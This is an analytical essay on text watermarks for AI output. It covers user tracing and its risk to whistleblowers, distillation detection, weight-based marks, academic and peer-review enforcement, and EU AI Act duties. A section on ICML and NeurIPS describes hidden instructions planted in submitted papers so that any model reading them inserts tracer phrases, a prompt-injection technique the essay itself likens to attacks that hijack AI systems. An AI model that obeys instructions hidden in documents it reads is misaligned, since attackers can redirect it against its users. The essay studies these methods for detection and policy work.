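The romance scam is a good case for tracing because the bot has to keep using the model, so closing its account interrupts the fraud. Tracing could also help with threats, if the sender has written enough text to trace. In a coordinated influence campaign, hundreds of posts under different names might carry the same account number, so the provider could see, without looking up the owner, that one account had produced them all.

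The same ability would let a provider connect everything a dissident or whistleblower had published under different names. Such a person may have good reasons to use a model, such as translating a statement or disguising a recognisable writing style. An invisible account number in the text would undo that protection without the writer knowing.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which provenance data could identify an anonymous source. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software under her own name, and by default it adds her account details to the content credential of every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, with her name still attached. The scenario concerns C2PA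 credentials, which she could have removed had she known about them. An identifying number hidden in a text's choice of words would be much harder to find or remove.

WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI, but it worries about what governments might add to them. The C2PA standard already allows identity details, so without changing the standard, a government could require journalists to register before their work can carry a verified credential. A well-meaning regulator could cause the same harm by accident. Text watermarks have a similar weakness, because once providers mark all their text, a government would only have to demand that the mark include an account number. Chinese law already requires identifiers for AI-generated content.

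*QuantileMark* (2026), another multi-bit watermark paper, defends tracing by arguing that the mark is passive and matters only if the user makes the text public. That protects private notes but not a whistleblower, whose purpose is to make something public. The paper also argues that the number is meaningless to outsiders because only the provider can extract it and link it to a user. This would stop a stranger or an employer from identifying the writer, but not a government that can compel the provider to name the user.

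As with ordinary watermarks, determined abusers can avoid the mark more easily than people who don't know it is there. Tracing is easiest to justify for automated abuse that produces thousands of words. It is harder to justify for a single anonymous post, because the evidence is weak and the harm to the writer can be severe.

Even a correctly read account number may not identify the right person. The account may be shared or stolen, as in the earlier examples, or a forged mark could carry someone else's number. Identifying the person is even harder when the account belongs to a business. If a clinic's chatbot writes a threatening message at a patient's request, the number identifies the clinic's account, and only the clinic's own records could show which patient was using the chatbot.

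The designers of these systems recommend some limits on tracing. *QuantileMark* recommends that providers use it strictly for safety and compliance, under strong privacy policies, and never for profiling. Guo and colleagues' warning about short texts implies that a partial match should only start an investigation. Park and colleagues reserve part of their signal for detecting whether a mark is present, so a provider could check this for outsiders without reading the account number. A provider could go further by giving each account a new random number every month and deleting each old list after a year. After that, nobody could link the marks still in the text to an account.

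## Protecting a model's owner against theft and copying

Tracing an account lets a provider cut off a customer who is copying its model. By then the copy may already exist, and the owner needs evidence about another company's model. An owner may want to prove any of three things:

1. A service is running the owner's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, after somebody stole or leaked them.
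2. A rival trained its own model on the owner's outputs.
3. A business is running an open-weight model in a way that its licence forbids, for example by selling access to it without permission.

The watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now use do not help against stolen weights or broken licences. The software that draws each token applies the watermark, and a thief who has the weights doesn't need that software. Christ, Gunn and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that anyone who holds the model can sample from its original probabilities with no loss of quality. If a stolen copy of Claude wrote the psychology passage this way, Anthropic's detector would score it like human writing.

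The same marks can help against distillation, because there the rival copies the marked text itself.

### How a student model picks up the mark

A rival may collect millions of marked answers and train a "student" model on them. In the earlier example, "overcast" had a 60% chance of coming next, and a single tournament layer whose bits favoured it raised that to 84%. A student that sees many such sentences learns a probability closer to 84%. Its word choices then agree with the key slightly more often than chance would explain, even though its developer has never seen the key and samples with ordinary random numbers.

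Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that an owner can detect this trace. They had a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers carrying a green-list mark, about 14 million tokens in total. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model, training it briefly on mixtures of marked and unmarked text to adapt it.

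Running the usual detector on the student's writing reveals very little. The student can learn which tokens the watermark favors only after word sequences that occurred in its training data, and the green list after any other sequence is unrelated to what it learned. Sander and colleagues therefore gave the student instructions like those the teacher had written, and scored only tokens that followed sequences common in the teacher's watermarked text. They used about 1.5 million tokens of answers and scored 600,000 of them.

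An owner who can run the student's weights can use a better test, feeding marked text through the student and recording which token it predicts next at each position. This recreates the contexts in which the student may have learned the preference, and 225,000 tokens were enough for this test.

The results also depend on whether the owner kept a record of the answers the rival collected. The last column below gives the p-value, the chance that a model with no marked training data would score at least as high.

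| Owner can run the student's weights | Owner has the rival's training answers | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| No | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Yes | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Yes | No | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

A second round of fine-tuning, on human writing, weakened the trace without erasing it. With 10% marked data, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

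The number of preceding tokens that determine the pattern matters more. In a test through an API, with a student trained entirely on marked text and 30,000 scored tokens, the typical p-value for green lists rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token to 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Aaronson's scheme followed the same trend. Longer sequences recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn each preference and the owner has fewer chances to test it. If Claude's mark uses four tokens, as Raschka reports, Anthropic would probably need far more text to find it in a rival's model. Using fewer tokens would make the mark easier to detect there, but it would also help forgers.

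The test would accuse innocent companies if it counted words that a model repeats from its prompt. The owner's prompts contain marked text, and models often reuse words from their prompts, so even a model that never trained on marked text can reproduce some of the mark. When Sander and colleagues counted these repeats, a student model with no marked training data got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they excluded the repeats, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Anyone who relies on a tiny p-value in a dispute should have to show the results of the same check on models known to have had no marked training data.

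### TextSeal and copied reasoning

Distillers often want a model's step-by-step reasoning, because it teaches a student model how to reach an answer. Sander and colleagues at Meta tested whether TextSeal, their 2026 watermark, survives this kind of copying. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters worked through 5,000 mathematics problems that the student, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, couldn't yet solve. The researchers removed wrong, unfinished and repetitive solutions, then fine-tuned the student on the remaining 2,352 watermarked ones. They did the same with Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text. All three watermarks used three preceding tokens.

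They then fed the training solutions back through each student and scored its most likely next token at between 1.4 and 2.2 million positions. The p-values were about 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal, 10⁻²⁵ for Aaronson's scheme and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text. In a comparison of ways to weight the tokens, the same paper gives 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal. Any of these values would rule out chance, but the two TextSeal figures differ by 74 orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to treat the exponent as precise.

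TextSeal led because its student had more training data. Aaronson's scheme produced more repetitive solutions, which the researchers discarded, leaving only 1,991 for training. When every student got the same amount of data, Aaronson's scheme left the strongest trace.

This was the easiest case for an owner. All of the student's fine-tuning data carried the mark, the researchers had the exact training text, and they could run the student themselves. The solutions averaged thousands of tokens, and a typical one was strongly marked on its own. The experiment shows that a trace of the watermark can pass to a student through copied reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often an owner would detect copying by a rival that mixes in other data and offers its model only through an API.

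The watermark also did not make the copying less useful. The student model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 64.5% to 79.9% after training on solutions watermarked with TextSeal, compared with 75.5% after training on unmarked ones.

### Marks placed in the weights

To guard against stolen weights and broken licences, the owner has to change the model itself. Christ and colleagues change the biases in the model's last layer, which are fixed amounts added to each token's logit. The owner draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to that token's bias. The list of numbers is the key. If the curve's standard deviation, ε, is 0.5, a token whose number is one standard deviation above zero gets about 1.65 times its former sampling weight, in every context and whoever runs the model.

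The detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in a text. In unmarked text, positive and negative numbers roughly cancel out, while in marked text the tokens with positive numbers turn up more often. When the model has plenty of choice, n distinct tokens give a total of about nε², with a standard deviation of about ε√n, so

z ≈ ε√n

At ε = 0.5, a text with 64 distinct tokens would give a z-score of about 4. Real text scores lower because it allows less choice. In tests on OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, the detector found at least 80% of watermarked responses of around 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or higher.

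Christ and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove the mark without ruining the model. To remove it, an attacker has to move the biases back towards their original values without knowing what those were. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the biases can change in 50,000 separate directions, so a random change rarely moves them the right way. The attacker therefore has to change the biases much more than the owner did, by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the vocabulary's size, and a change that large spoils the text.

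The proof assumes that the marked biases are the attacker's best guess at the originals, with errors equally likely in every direction. The guarantee that the mark remains detectable in the text also requires that the attacker change only those biases, and that the text have enough distinct tokens and enough places where the model had several plausible next tokens.

The assumption about the attacker's knowledge looks the weakest. Ordinary human writing shows roughly how common each word should be, and people routinely fine-tune downloaded models on such writing. In the experiments, the attacker only added random noise to the biases. At the strongest setting, noise twice as large as the mark reduced the quality score to 0 out of 100, compared with 60 for unmarked text, while the detector still found at least half of the responses. This is good evidence that the mark survives blind tampering,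 but the experiments didn't test fine-tuning.

In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek tested fine-tuning directly. Their method, Watermarking of Experts, is for models with many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. The owner uses a secret number to select three experts in the later layers and a fixed green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary. The owner then trains those experts to make green tokens more likely, without changing the rest of the model.

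To test a text, the owner runs it through a marked copy of the model to find the positions where the secret experts were active. The detector counts the green tokens that follow and compares the count with the predictions of an unmarked copy:

z = (H − Σμ) / √(Σμ(1 − μ))

H is the number of green tokens at those positions, and μ is the total probability that the unmarked model gave to green tokens at each one. A predictable green word therefore hardly counts as evidence.

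Across eight models, the detector found 92.5% of marked 300-token texts on average at a 1% false positive target. For two of the models, te Lintelo and colleagues also measured how well the mark survived:

| Text tested | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| From the marked model | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on other text | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| From a student trained on the marked model's text | 79.2% | 81.1% |
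| Paraphrased by another model | 34.9% | 57.0% |

An older method that spreads a green-list preference across all the weights fell below 19% after the same fine-tuning. The students were Llama models without experts, and each was trained on 40,000 marked texts. The detector flagged only 1.3 to 1.4% of texts from students of the unmarked models. It could recognise a single text by a student, whereas the tests for sampling marks scored many thousands of tokens. The fixed green list probably explains much of this, because the student can learn one preference instead of a separate one for each sequence of words.

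Fixed preferences make the text less natural, however, raising perplexity by 14% on average. Benchmark accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points overall, but by 1.8 points on a coding test. The detector finds only about half of watermarked 100-token texts, and it has to run two copies of a large model to check each text. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unwatermarked texts when the software that generated them had always chosen the most likely word, so the owner would need a separate threshold for such text.

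The unmarked weights must stay secret, because comparing them with the marked weights would reveal which experts the owner changed. A company that has already published an unmarked model therefore can't protect it by releasing a marked version later.

### What the evidence proves

A mark in the weights can identify the model behind a service's text, but it doesn't show how the service got access to that model. The service may be a paying customer that passes questions to the owner's API. If the owner also marks all API text during sampling, a passage with the weight mark but not the sampling mark probably came from outside the API. The source could still be a stolen copy or a student model distilled from the original, because the detector for Watermarking of Experts flags most text from both. An owner who wants to allege theft of the weights needs other evidence, such as records of a break-in.

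Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that marking a model suits its provider's interests but faces new challenges in open-source ecosystems. For example, everyone who downloads a public model gets the same mark, including users who obey the licence. The owner can use the mark to refute a business's claim to have built its own model, but needs the licence and facts about the business to show a breach. An owner who licenses a model privately could mark each customer's copy differently, so that a leaked copy could be traced to that customer.

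In a distillation dispute, a trace of the watermark shows that marked text entered the training data, but not who put it there. The developer may have scraped it from the public web. Sander and colleagues also raise the possibility that crowd workers used ChatGPT for tasks the developer paid them to do. A developer who wants to keep such text out can't recognise it without the provider's key or access to its detector. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying third-party conversations as a distillation route that remains hard to stop. A company that buys them may never have accepted the provider's terms.

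Even deliberate distillation may not legally count as theft. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody can hold copyright in a model's outputs. Without that copyright, an owner would depend heavily on its terms of service, and would have to show that the rival, or someone acting for it, had agreed to them and broken them.

Provider logs can supply some of the missing evidence. In the 2024 experiments, the trace was much stronger when the owner tested the student model on the same answers it had been trained on. If a rival's model shows a strong trace on answers sent to a group of suspicious accounts, but only a weak one on similar watermarked answers that nobody received, it was probably trained on the answers those accounts collected. Payment records or network addresses might then connect the accounts to the rival.

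But the watermark adds less when the owner has such good records. Sander and colleagues found that a test for memorised text could also reach a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ without any watermark, if the owner had the exact training answers and could run the student model. The watermark is most useful when the owner doesn't know which answers the rival took, or can query the rival's model only through an API.

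The owner should also be able to prove that it chose the key before it saw the rival's model. Someone who tried 100,000 keys on an innocent model would expect one of them to give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ by chance. The owner could rule this out by depositing a sealed record of the key with a third party beforehand.

The distillation accusations of 2026 put evidence about accounts and requests first. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including those three, in a joint cybersecurity advisory. The agencies described requests that passed through proxies, resellers and shared subscriptions, beginning in late 2024 at the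 latest.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported attempts since July to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. A trace in one of Moonshot's models would have made that link more credible.

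Anthropic's and OpenAI's current marks probably came too late to provide one. Anthropic announced its mark six months after its February accusation, and OpenAI began marking text in October, after disrupting the campaign. Google was in a better position because it had tested its mark on live Gemini traffic by 2024. Future disputes over Claude could be different, since Anthropic now marks its new models' text worldwide. OpenAI's mark would still be absent from answers that a rival collected from ChatGPT outside the EU.

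Blocking a rival from harvesting a model's text may protect the owner better than proving afterwards that it happened. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that new methods reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. A rival that collects that much less watermarked text has less to train on, but its model will also carry a fainter trace of the watermark.

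### Filtering training data and checking benchmarks

A provider can also use its detector to keep its models' writing out of its own training data. One reason to do this is model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from machine-written text. Such filtering is one of the oldest uses of watermarks for machine-generated text. Sander and colleagues trace this use to a 2011 method that Google Translate presumably used to recognise its own translations.

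Mistakes do much less harm when a provider filters its training data than when it accuses someone. At a 1% false positive rate, the filter discards about one human-written page in a hundred, which is usually acceptable. It still lets in marked passages that the detector misses and text from other companies' models.

Benchmark designers can use the trace to find out whether a model has trained on their test questions, which would inflate its score. Before publishing the questions, the designers have a language model reword them with a watermark. If a model later shows the trace, it has probably trained on the questions. Having the exact text makes the trace easier to detect, but a benchmark contains far fewer tokens than a distillation campaign collects, so a model that trained on the questions only once may show no detectable trace. The score is unreliable whether the developer included the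 questions deliberately or scraped them by accident.

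## Enforcing rules on AI use in schools, publishing and peer review

A university that finds ChatGPT's watermark in an essay may accuse the student of cheating, whereas a benchmark designer can discard a suspicious score without accusing anyone. The student could lose a degree if the university is wrong. Before it acts, the university has to establish that its rule forbids what the student did, that the rule covers this text and that the watermark is real. It also has to hear the student's answer.

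### From a mark to a broken rule

A watermark is evidence that a model helped produce the words, but many rules allow some help. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each of its 2026 reviewers to one of two policies. Policy A banned language models except for incidental use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish the finished review, but not to summarise the paper, look for its weaknesses or write the review.

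A provider's watermark in a review would be good evidence of a breach under Policy A but would prove very little under Policy B, because the model may only have polished the reviewer's own draft. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed the conference's reviewers for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* and found that 73.8% of those who had used a model had used it to edit or polish their own text.

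A journal has a similar problem if an author declares that no AI tool was used on the manuscript and a detector then finds Claude's watermark. The author may have lied, or may have paid a language-editing firm that used Claude without saying so. Asking for a corrected declaration does little harm to an honest author, whereas retracting the paper could do a lot.

The university also has to check which words carry the watermark. An essay about chatbots could test positive only because it quotes a properly attributed page of ChatGPT's answers.

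To judge whether the watermark is real, the university needs to know the false positive rate, which it should have set beforehand, and how many detectors and essays it tried. Running the same detector on the same essay again adds no evidence, because the same key and words give the same score. Running it on another essay by the same student would be a new test.

The student may have an explanation that a detector can't reveal, such as a handwritten draft in Portuguese or a tutor's permission to use a translator. Drafts and edit histories help, but they can mislead. Constantin (2026) says in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that the detectors meant to catch cheats are now beaten by "humanisers", which reword machine-written text, and "autotypers", which type a finished text into a document as if somebody were composing it. A missing draft doesn't prove cheating, since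 many people don't keep their drafts.

### How many flagged students are innocent

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays with a detector that flags 80% of marked texts and 1% of unmarked ones, the rates OpenAI reports for short psychology passages. If 100 of the essays are machine-written, the detector catches 80 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. If only 10 are machine-written, it catches 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the flagged students are innocent.

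If π is the share of essays that are machine-written, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged essays that are machine-written is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Editing lowers d but does not change f. For edited essays, the table uses 17%, which is OpenAI's detection rate for 400-token passages with a quarter of their words replaced.

| Machine-written essays in 1,000 | Detection rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged essays that are machine-written |
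|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 17% | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| 10 | 17% | about 2 | about 10 | 15% |

Most essays are longer than 200 tokens, so the detector should find more than 80% of the unedited watermarked ones. But it would still wrongly flag 9 or 10 students, because the university chose a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate.

A stricter threshold would be much better for disciplinary cases, if the provider lets the university choose it. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector would wrongly flag about one student and find about 53 of the 100 unedited essays, based on the earlier estimate for 200-token passages. It would find hardly any of the edited essays.

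No detection threshold can screen out students whose essays carry a real watermark for an innocent reason. Suppose that, besides the 100 students who cheated, 50 wrote their own essays and then had a model translate or reword them, as the rule allowed. The detector would flag 80 of the cheats, 40 of these 50, and 8 or 9 of the remaining students by chance. Only 62% of the flagged students would have broken the rule, and far more of the innocent students would be flagged because of a real watermark than by chance.

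The university must also make sure that the 1% false-positive rate holds for its own students' writing. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) proposes a conformal method, which compares an essay's score with those of similar past essays instead of relying on a formula. An unmarked essay has a 1-in-100 chance of scoring highest among 100 comparable essays, so a 1% threshold requires at least 99 unmarked essays for comparison. A teacher with only 30 can't get below about 3%. The paper treats small classes as a separate problem, along with small groups of students whose essays differ from the rest.

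### Several essays by one student

If a university tested every essay at a 1% false positive rate, an honest student who submitted 40 essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false match and a 6% chance of at least two. Whoever hears such a case has to know about the 38 or 39 negative results as well as the matches.

Two matches in two essays by the same student are much stronger evidence, because the university would expect only one in 10,000 honest students to match twice by chance.

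That calculation assumes that the errors are independent. With watermarks they nearly are, because chance scores depend on the key, but not when essays share text. A paragraph reused in a second essay gets the same score again. If a teacher drafted the assignment sheet with ChatGPT and the students quote it at length, half the class may match. A student may also match every time for the same innocent reason, such as having Claude translate every essay, so ten matches would be no better evidence of cheating than one.

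Classifier errors are much less independent, because a person's style carries over from one essay to the next. If a classifier always flagged the same 1% of honest students and no others, ten honest students in 1,000 would have five out of five essays flagged. If the errors were independent, the chance of this happening to a given student would be one in ten billion. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) also points out that people's styles change as they read more machine-written text, so old human writing is a poor guide to what people write now.

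### Hidden instructions in the document

A university that wants to use a provider's watermark needs access to the provider's detector. An in-context watermark avoids this. A teacher or conference organiser hides an instruction in a document, telling any model that reads the file to include a particular phrase in its answer. If a submitted paper contains such an instruction and the phrase turns up in a review, somebody probably gave the paper to a model and copied its output. Liu and colleagues consider this approach well suited to organisers and educators because it lets them detect AI use without lowering quality for users or requiring anything of providers except that their models follow the instruction.

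Rao and colleagues tested several kinds of phrase on models that were current in early 2025. An invented citation at the start of the review, made of a random surname and year, worked best. When the instruction was in white text, the citation appeared in 98.6% of the reviews. More than 94% of marked reviews kept their phrase after another model reworded them. A provider's watermark rarely survives rewording, but a citation is a single item that doesn't need to change when the text is reworded.

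The organisers must draw the phrase at random. Rao and colleagues had 109,989 possible citations, so even a person who happened to open with one of them would have only a one-in-109,989 chance of matching the one drawn. This holds for any writing style, because the draw did not depend on the person.

When thousands of reviews are tested, the usual correction for multiple tests is too strict to flag any of them. It would divide an overall 1% error rate among, say, 10,000 reviews, leaving one in a million for each, but the probability of a chance match is never below one in 109,989. Rao and colleagues count how often any phrase from the list appears in any of the reviews, before looking at which phrase belongs to which paper. If the total is no more than 1% of the number of phrases on the list, here about 1,100, they can flag every match and keep the chance of even one false accusation below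 1%. If the total is higher, they first drop the reviews and phrases that cause the most coincidences. In tests on more than 10,000 reviews of papers without hidden instructions, the method produced no false positives.

The method's weakness is that it relies on models following instructions hidden in a document. Attackers use the same trick to hijack AI systems, so developers have good reason to train models to ignore such instructions. The phrase will appear less often if that training succeeds.

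### What happened at ICML 2026

ICML used hidden instructions to enforce Policy A, its ban on AI use in reviewing. Reviewers were placed under Policy A only if they had chosen it or said in advance that they would accept either policy. ICML warned that reviewers who broke the policy could have their own papers rejected.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the conference's statement, describes the procedure. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the paper to include both in any review. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person then checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it. The organisers did not use classifiers.

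The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A, and deleted those reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 had to review others' work in return for submitting their own. The organisers rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000, which is believable. A human review that contains exactly two of the 170,000 phrases has about a one-in-14-billion chance of containing the right two. A false match is more likely in a review with more of the phrases, because it contains more pairs. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A contained eight phrases, the chance of at least one false match would be almost exactly 1 in 10,000. A detector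 with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 530 of these reviews.

The strength of the case also depended on the rule. Policy A forbade all use, so it didn't matter how much of the review the model had written. Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. ICML also held reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, which made it less important who had typed the words. The same test flagged about 2.9% of reviews under Policy B, but the organisers took no action on them. Policy B allowed reviewers to give the paper to a model and use it to polish the review, so the phrases could have appeared in a review without any breach of the rule.

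ICML did less well at giving the reviewers a hearing. Its statement mentions no opportunity to respond before the organisers rejected the reviewers' papers, though it includes thanks to people who wrote to accept responsibility. A reply would rarely have changed the finding, because coincidence was so unlikely, but it might have changed the penalty. Rejecting a paper also hurts co-authors who had nothing to do with the review.

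Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method caught only careless users. It was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and models didn't always follow the hidden instructions. Kim and colleagues later ran an anonymous survey that excluded people already caught, and 22.5% of the respondents under Policy A said they had broken the rule by using a model. If the respondents were typical, the method caught about one in six of the reviewers who broke the rule, or fewer if some respondents didn't admit it. Several respondents praised the method but called it "already obsolete".

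NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions and met more public resistance. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer objects that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, and he withdrew the flag only after finding another in a second paper. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replies that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot.

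Auer's mistake is the more serious objection, because it harmed authors who had done nothing wrong. Organisers can reduce that harm by warning reviewers that papers may contain instructions. The phrases NeurIPS chose are also worrying. One was "This work addresses the central challenge", which a person could easily write, and another reviewer found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. If NeurIPS relied on such phrases alone, ICML's tiny error rate wouldn't apply. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details.

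### Who bears the burden

Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites a 2023 test of seven classifiers on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The classifiers wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Vendors of newer products claim far lower error rates, but the test is still a good reason not to trust an average error rate, which can hide a much higher rate for one group. A watermark detector doesn't judge style, so it should wrongly flag native and non-native writers by chance at about the same rate.

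Genuine marks will appear more often in some people's work than in others'. People who write in a second language have more reason to have a model translate or reword their work, as do some people with dyslexia and people who dictate because they can't easily type. They will make up a large part of the students in the earlier example whose work carried a real mark but who broke no rule. Even if the university clears them all, they will have had to explain themselves when their classmates didn't, and some may have to reveal a disability to do so.

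Hidden instructions avoid flagging some of these people. If a reviewer writes a review and gives a model only that text to polish, the model never receives the instruction. But a screen reader works from the text in a file and may read a hidden instruction aloud. A blind student could take it for part of the assignment and include the phrase in good faith. A teacher who uses this method needs to check whether this happened before treating the phrase as evidence.

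Determined cheats are also the most likely to rewrite a model's text. Suppose 50 students hand in a model's text unchanged and another 50 edit theirs enough to lower the detection rate to 17%. The detector would find 40 of the first group and 8 or 9 of the second. Some of Kim and colleagues' respondents made a similar complaint about bans in general, saying that unenforceable ones "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

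Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers can record, without stigma, how they used a model. Schools could offer students a similar form. If a student has already declared that Claude translated an essay, the school doesn't need to investigate when it detects Claude's watermark in the text.

### Whether to use a mark in a disciplinary case

The best argument for using watermarks is that a match can add a great deal to other evidence. Suppose an essay cites books that don't exist, so the teacher thinks there is about a 50% chance that the student used a model. If the test detects 80% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a match raises that probability to almost 99%. If a university runs the same test on 1,000 essays, of which 10 are machine-written, a match raises the probability from 1% to only about 45%. Universities should therefore test essays that somebody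 already has a reason to question, instead of testing every essay and looking for other evidence after a match.

The student's answers can then resolve much of the doubt the watermark leaves, since someone who wrote the essay should be able to explain its argument and say why a source matters. It would be fairer if the questioner didn't know about the match, because nervous answers sound worse to someone who already suspects cheating. According to 樊, Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain report, likewise regards the watermark as a lead for further checking.

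The argument against any disciplinary use of watermarks begins with the accused student, who can't check the match because the key is secret and the detector is closed to the public. The university can't check it independently either, and OpenAI's detector doesn't even report a score. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism detectors, points out that a copied paragraph had a source and a date, which made the evidence hold up in a hearing.

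Another option is to change how universities assess students. Goldbach wants them to assess how students develop and defend their work. Research for England's higher education regulator, which Goldbach cites, found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assignments to a high standard with little effort. Supervised work and oral questions take more staff time, but they also catch students who use models that don't watermark their text.

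The objection about checking seems to rule out punishing anyone on a match alone. It is a weaker objection to talking to a student because of a match, provided the other evidence would justify a penalty by itself. ICML could go further because its rule banned all use, its reviewers had accepted the rule, and anyone with the paper's file and the review could look for the two phrases. A university that wants to rely on a provider's mark should at least get the exact score, the false positive rate and the number of tests in writing, and give them to the student before the hearing.

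## Meeting legal duties to mark AI text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act creates two duties for text. Providers must put a hidden mark in most of what their systems write. Deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems, must put a visible label on a much smaller group of published texts. If a newspaper prints an article written by ChatGPT, OpenAI has to mark the text and the newspaper may have to label it.

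### What providers have to mark

Article 50(2) requires providers to make AI-generated text, audio, images and video "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but a late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Providers do not have to mark text generated before August.

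According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that marks its text without making a detector available has not complied with the Act. The guidelines are meant to help the authorities that enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

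The Commission leaves several kinds of output out of the duty:

- single words, image captions and similar fragments
- computer code, including the comments in it
- messages that only other machines will read
- a model's intermediate reasoning
- technical documents that stay inside a company, under strict conditions

The exemption for code makes little difference, since watermarks barely work in code. Mathematics is nearly as hard to mark but is not exempt, so providers will presumably rely on the words "technically feasible" to justify leaving it unmarked. The law also exempts reasoning, so it does not require a mark in the text that distillers most want to copy.

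The Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The Commission counts grammar correction, reformatting and translation as exempt, but not summaries, or paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning. Puccetti had looked to scientific conference policies for a definition of assistance, and these generally allow a model to contribute wording but not ideas. The Commission's test is stricter, because an edit that materially changes the style goes beyond standard editing even if all the ideas are the author's.

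A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Anyone can lodge a complaint. National authorities enforce the duty, but the Commission's AI Office handles systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that are built on the provider's own general-purpose model.

The European Commission states that marking concerns how a text was made, not who made it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. The duty therefore doesn't give providers a reason to trace their users, and a company that wanted to hide users' account numbers in its text would need some other legal basis.

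### What the Code of Practice asks for

The law doesn't specify which marks a provider must use. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail which ones to use, and the Commission has accepted it as adequate. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can cite the Code to show how they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Other companies have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions from the authorities.

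For most content, the Code requires both a digitally signed record in the file and a watermark in the content itself. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it has nowhere to store a signed record. The psychology passage would therefore need both marks if ChatGPT delivered it as a PDF, but only the watermark if it appeared as a chat answer. It is unclear which rule applies to web pages, because Bontcheva and colleagues list HTML files as an example of text that needs both marks and "text that is shown on a website" as an example of text that needs only a watermark.

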